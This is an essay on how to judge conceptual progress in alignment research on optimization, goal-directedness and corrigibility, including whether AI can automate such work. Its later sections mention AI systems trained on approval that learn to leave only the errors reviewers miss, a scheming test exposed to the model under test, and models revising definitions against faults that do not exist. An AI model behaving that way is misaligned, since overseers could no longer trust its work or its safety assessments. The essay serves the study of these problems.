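The alignment researcher Adam Shimi would judge deconfusion by its application. Shimi describes it as resolving confusion about an idea by explaining it in terms of better understood ones, with an application in mind. The aim is to find the version of the idea that helps with that application, as biologists did with fish, rather than the idea's essence. On this view, a definition of corrigibility could be clear enough to plan an experiment but too vague to write a proof.

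Shimi applied the standard to this account of deconfusion, which was originally going to have a joke title about deconfusing deconfusion. After a conversation with Soares, Shimi agreed that the title did not fit, because the account had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do.

Shimi also claims that deconfusion is easier to check than most formal research, because we can see whether it helps with the application. But Shimi allows anything to count as an application, including curiosity, and almost any definition satisfies somebody's curiosity. The check works only if researchers name the application before they start and choose one where failure would be visible.

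Another participant in the discussion objected that formalization is the real check. On this view, someone who has completely deconfused a concept should be able to formalize it with little extra work, and inability to do so is a warning sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the test is whether we understand a property well enough to write a program that has it. Shimi replied that alignment researchers make good use of concepts such as deception that nobody has fully formalized, and that people overrate formal work because it looks more serious.

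Shimi and the critic ended up with similar views. Shimi agreed that a completely deconfused concept would allow a formal definition, and the critic agreed that people can make progress without one and can also formalize a concept badly. Formalization is best understood as a severe test of exactness, Carnap's second criterion, but it can't test similarity or fruitfulness. For example, the definition of MEG is completely formal, but people still disagree about whether it measures the right thing.

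### Classifying new cases

These standards are more useful as tests with observable results. One test follows from Soares's point that people can pass a clarified idea on to others. Archimedes could solve calculus problems, but many people could learn calculus only after others had formalized his kind of intuition. If a clarification of "optimization" has worked, people who learn it should agree more often about systems they have not seen before.

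We can use Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, to measure whether a new definition helps people classify systems more consistently. Suppose two people judge whether each of 100 unfamiliar systems is an optimizer, and they agree on 70. If each answers "optimizer" half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. If they learn a new definition and then agree on 85, kappa rises to 0.7.

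*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) reports numbers of this kind for a related task. The study started with simple definitions of 20 everyday concepts. One language model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition to deal with it, and the two steps were repeated. For instance, one definition described a game as an activity done for fun, and the counterexample was a stressed professional poker player who is not enjoying the game.

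Five people with philosophical training, including both authors, judged 60 of these counterexamples. All five accepted the poker player counterexample, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 across pairs of judges. The pair that agreed most often did so 78% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.34 because two people who reject most counterexamples will often agree by chance. Even people who know the method well agree only moderately about whether a definition fails, so a new definition of "goal" should not have to produce perfect agreement.

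People can game this test by choosing an exact definition that has little to do with the original concept. For example, if we define an optimizer as anything that contains an electrical circuit, almost everyone will classify new cases the same way. People can also game the test by choosing cases that their definition handles easily, so somebody else should choose the cases.

Another way to cheat is to add a clause for every difficult case, as the models did. In chains of 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. According to another model's ratings, accuracy stopped improving after the first two rounds, and the longer definitions often read like lists of special cases. The share of counterexamples that the rating model considered valid fell from 48% to 9%, so most of the later revisions probably responded to faults that did not exist. The models dated from 2025 or earlier,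 and newer ones may do better. But human researchers can patch a definition in the same way, and testing the finished definition on cases held back until then would expose the patching.

### Independent definitions

When several people independently arrive at the same concept, it probably reflects more than personal preference. For example, in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact account of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate. Church used rules for rewriting formulas, and Turing used an imaginary machine that writes symbols on a tape. Turing proved that the two accounts cover the same functions, which did a lot to convince mathematicians that both were right.

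Agreement among researchers is weak evidence of conceptual progress when they did not work independently. Every later definition of optimization excludes the bottle cap, but their writers already knew the example and what answer to give. Definitions of goal-directedness have a similar problem, because Everitt worked on three of the measures. Those three measures still disagree about some cases, which is more informative than agreement would have been.

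When definitions fail to converge, the concept itself may be the problem. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, the concepts that were easy to attack in one chain of revisions tended to be easy to attack in the others. The judging model rated 55% of the counterexamples to definitions of "neighbor" as valid, but only 12% of those to definitions of "mistake". The definitions of "expert" switched between requiring and not requiring an understanding of principles about four times in a chain of ten rounds. A word like this may cover two things that are better separated, as Demski did with selection and control.

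### Avoiding a known mistake

We can ask whether a definition stops people from making a particular mistake, instead of asking whether it is good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) argue in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can often agree about the quality of an argument even when they can't agree about its conclusion. They collected 951 critiques of 442 short arguments and rated each critique on criteria such as correctness, clarity and how central the part it targets is to the argument.

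One of the arguments claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. Another critique finds the "ought" in the second premise, since a belief that Bertie ought to do something is true only if he ought to do it. The same raters gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1. They did not have to settle whether an "ought" can be derived from an "is" to score the critiques.

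Researchers could test a clarification in the same way. They could give people arguments that contain a stated mistake, such as inferring that a system must be an optimizer because it produces unusually good results. If people who have learned the new distinction spot the mistake more often than people who have not, the clarification has had a definite benefit. Raters should not know who has learned the distinction. Using many raters would also be wise, because Emery Cooper alone supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings in the dataset.

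People can fake success on this test by choosing a mistake that hardly anybody makes. Soares's examples of confused remarks from 1998 include the argument that nothing can be dangerously smarter than humans because humans can, in principle, carry out any computation. A critic could fairly ask for examples of serious people arguing this. Students may also learn to avoid a phrase while making the same mistake in other words, so the test arguments should not use the vocabulary of the lesson.

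### Making new work possible

A better concept may also let people prove a theorem or design an experiment that they could not have stated before. Of the tests, this is the closest to Carnap's fruitfulness and Shan's usefulness. The concept does not have to predict the experiment's result. For example, Thornley described an agent that has preferences only between runs of the same length. Cullen and colleagues could not have measured whether their agents had this property before somebody described it.

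However, it is easy to prove theorems about almost any exact definition. A theorem is better evidence of progress if it answers a question people had before they had the definition. Soares thought that logical inductors give at least a clue about why people use words like "probably" when reasoning about mathematics. People had wondered about this long before 2016, so this clue is a better reason to value the logical induction criterion than the number of theorems that follow from it.

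Researchers can attach a fashionable concept to experiments they would have run anyway. The Sokoban experiments, for instance, hardly depended on the term "mesa-optimizer". To tell whether a concept made an experiment possible, we have to identify a step that depended on it.

### Optimization, goal-directedness and corrigibility compared

The table applies the four tests to the concepts that alignment researchers have worked on most. The answers about classifying new cases are estimates, because none of the researchers whose definitions appear in the table measured how consistently people apply them.

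| Test | Optimization | Goal-directedness | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| People classify new cases more consistently | Probably for things like bottle caps, but not for things like thermostats and trees | Probably, once they agree on the available actions, the outcomes and the baseline | Probably for obeying a shutdown command, but not for how much effort to spend on staying stoppable |
| Independent definitions converge | No | No. Kenton and colleagues exclude the rock that blocks a pipe, and MEG can give it the highest score | Not on the requirements, but partly on why they conflict |
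| People can avoid a stated mistake | Yes: inferring that something optimizes from its good results | Yes: inferring from a diagram that a recommender system has no incentive to influence people, when the diagram omits where the user model came from | Yes: assuming that an agent with no objection to shutdown will keep its off-switch working |
| New theorems or experiments become possible | Weakly. The concept gave researchers a reason to look for a learned goal, but did not specify what to measure | Yes, though none that links a system's score to seeking resources | Yes, including Thornley's theorems and the training of neutral agents |

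Corrigibility is the clearest example of conceptual progress because Soares and colleagues began with explicit requirements. Other people could then prove that the requirements conflict and check whether a proposed agent avoids the conflict. It is much harder to show that a vague word has become clear enough. The partial agreement about why the requirements conflict is also encouraging, although Thornley and Nayebi both started from the earlier work, so their conclusions are not independent of it.

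All three concepts pass the test about mistakes, so it may be the easiest to pass. The mistakes are real, but researchers noticed them while working on the concepts, and people naturally remember the mistakes their own work corrects. Correcting a mistake that outsiders had been making for their own reasons would be a stronger result. The recommender system example comes closest, because the earlier conclusion could have affected how somebody built a product.

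Several tests together are harder to fake than one. Defining an optimizer as anything with a circuit would produce consistent answers, but it would not help anyone see what is wrong with the inference from good results. A definition with a clause for every known case might correct known mistakes but would do badly on new cases. A clarification that passes only one test therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes three, even if its result on that test is impressive.

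### Conceptual work done by AI

AI systems can now produce definitions, counterexamples and arguments much faster than people can read them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers how people could judge such work and divides research into three kinds. In the first, people only need to see whether a number goes up, such as a benchmark score. In the second, which Carlsmith calls normal science and which includes mathematics, they can rely on experiments or formal methods. In the third, conceptual research, they can rely on little more than thinking and arguing about the work.

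Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by the skills needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but it is not conceptual research in this sense because people could check its mathematics and predictions. Work by Kenton, Garrabrant, Hubinger and their colleagues does qualify. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating such research, since disagreements in philosophy and politics last much longer than those in the sciences.

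Philosophers agree more about which work is good than about which conclusions are true, and that may be enough to train AI systems to do work as good as the best humans do. Carlsmith suggests automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using that automated research to study how well AI systems reason about questions that people can't easily check. As AI systems have improved, researchers have also become able to test some ideas about deception and oversight that they could previously only argue about.

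Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, are more worried. They call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success, and they are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If developers train AI systems on people's approval of such work, the systems learn to avoid the errors that people notice, so the remaining errors are mostly those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may also be unlike human errors. For example, an AI system might store a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see the name.

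In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that people may not get a second chance if a mistaken safety assessment leads them to deploy a dangerous system. Errors in definitions are especially easy to carry forward, because every later result that uses the definition will contain them.

Experiments with language models give this worry some support. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the same 60 counterexamples as Drucker and Mahowald's human judges and accepted 60% of them, while the people accepted 32% on average. When a person and the model disagreed about a counterexample, the model was the one that accepted it in 96 of 108 cases. The model usually quoted a clause of the definition and explained at some length what was wrong with it, while the people often gave a short verdict such as "seems totally fine". A reader who judged by how thorough the explanations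 were would tend to side with the model.

In the Aunt Dahlia case, Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique's strength 0.9 out of 1. Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models did better on their dataset overall, but that letting models reason at length before answering usually did not help. These models are now old, and the trend suggests that current ones judge arguments better, but it doesn't show whether their remaining mistakes are easier or harder for people to notice.

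The observable tests are still useful when AI systems do the conceptual work, but some become easier to pass without real progress. A model can generate thousands of new cases in a few minutes, which makes it easy to test how consistently people apply a definition. People should choose at least some of the cases themselves, in case the model's examples fail to expose the weaknesses in its own definition. Agreement between definitions becomes much weaker evidence. Bowkis and colleagues note that copies of a model share the same parameters and that different models often learn from similar data, so ten systems that propose the same definition may be repeating a single mistake.

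### What a proof checker cannot settle

Machine-checked proofs, which had become common by 2026, remove doubt about whether a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. A researcher or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. If the program accepts the proof, people can be sure the theorem follows without trusting the author or even understanding the proof.

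Researchers still have to decide whether the definitions are the right ones. Cooper and colleagues make the same distinction. They count whether a formalization faithfully represents an intuitive concept as a conceptual question, but not whether a set of axioms about voting is inconsistent, because people have an accepted way to settle that.

Nayebi's utility for keeping the off-switch usable also penalizes repairing it. Lean could verify every step of a proof about this utility without revealing the problem, because the proof would be correct. To find the problem, someone has to read the definition, think of a broken switch, and notice that the formula gives the wrong answer.
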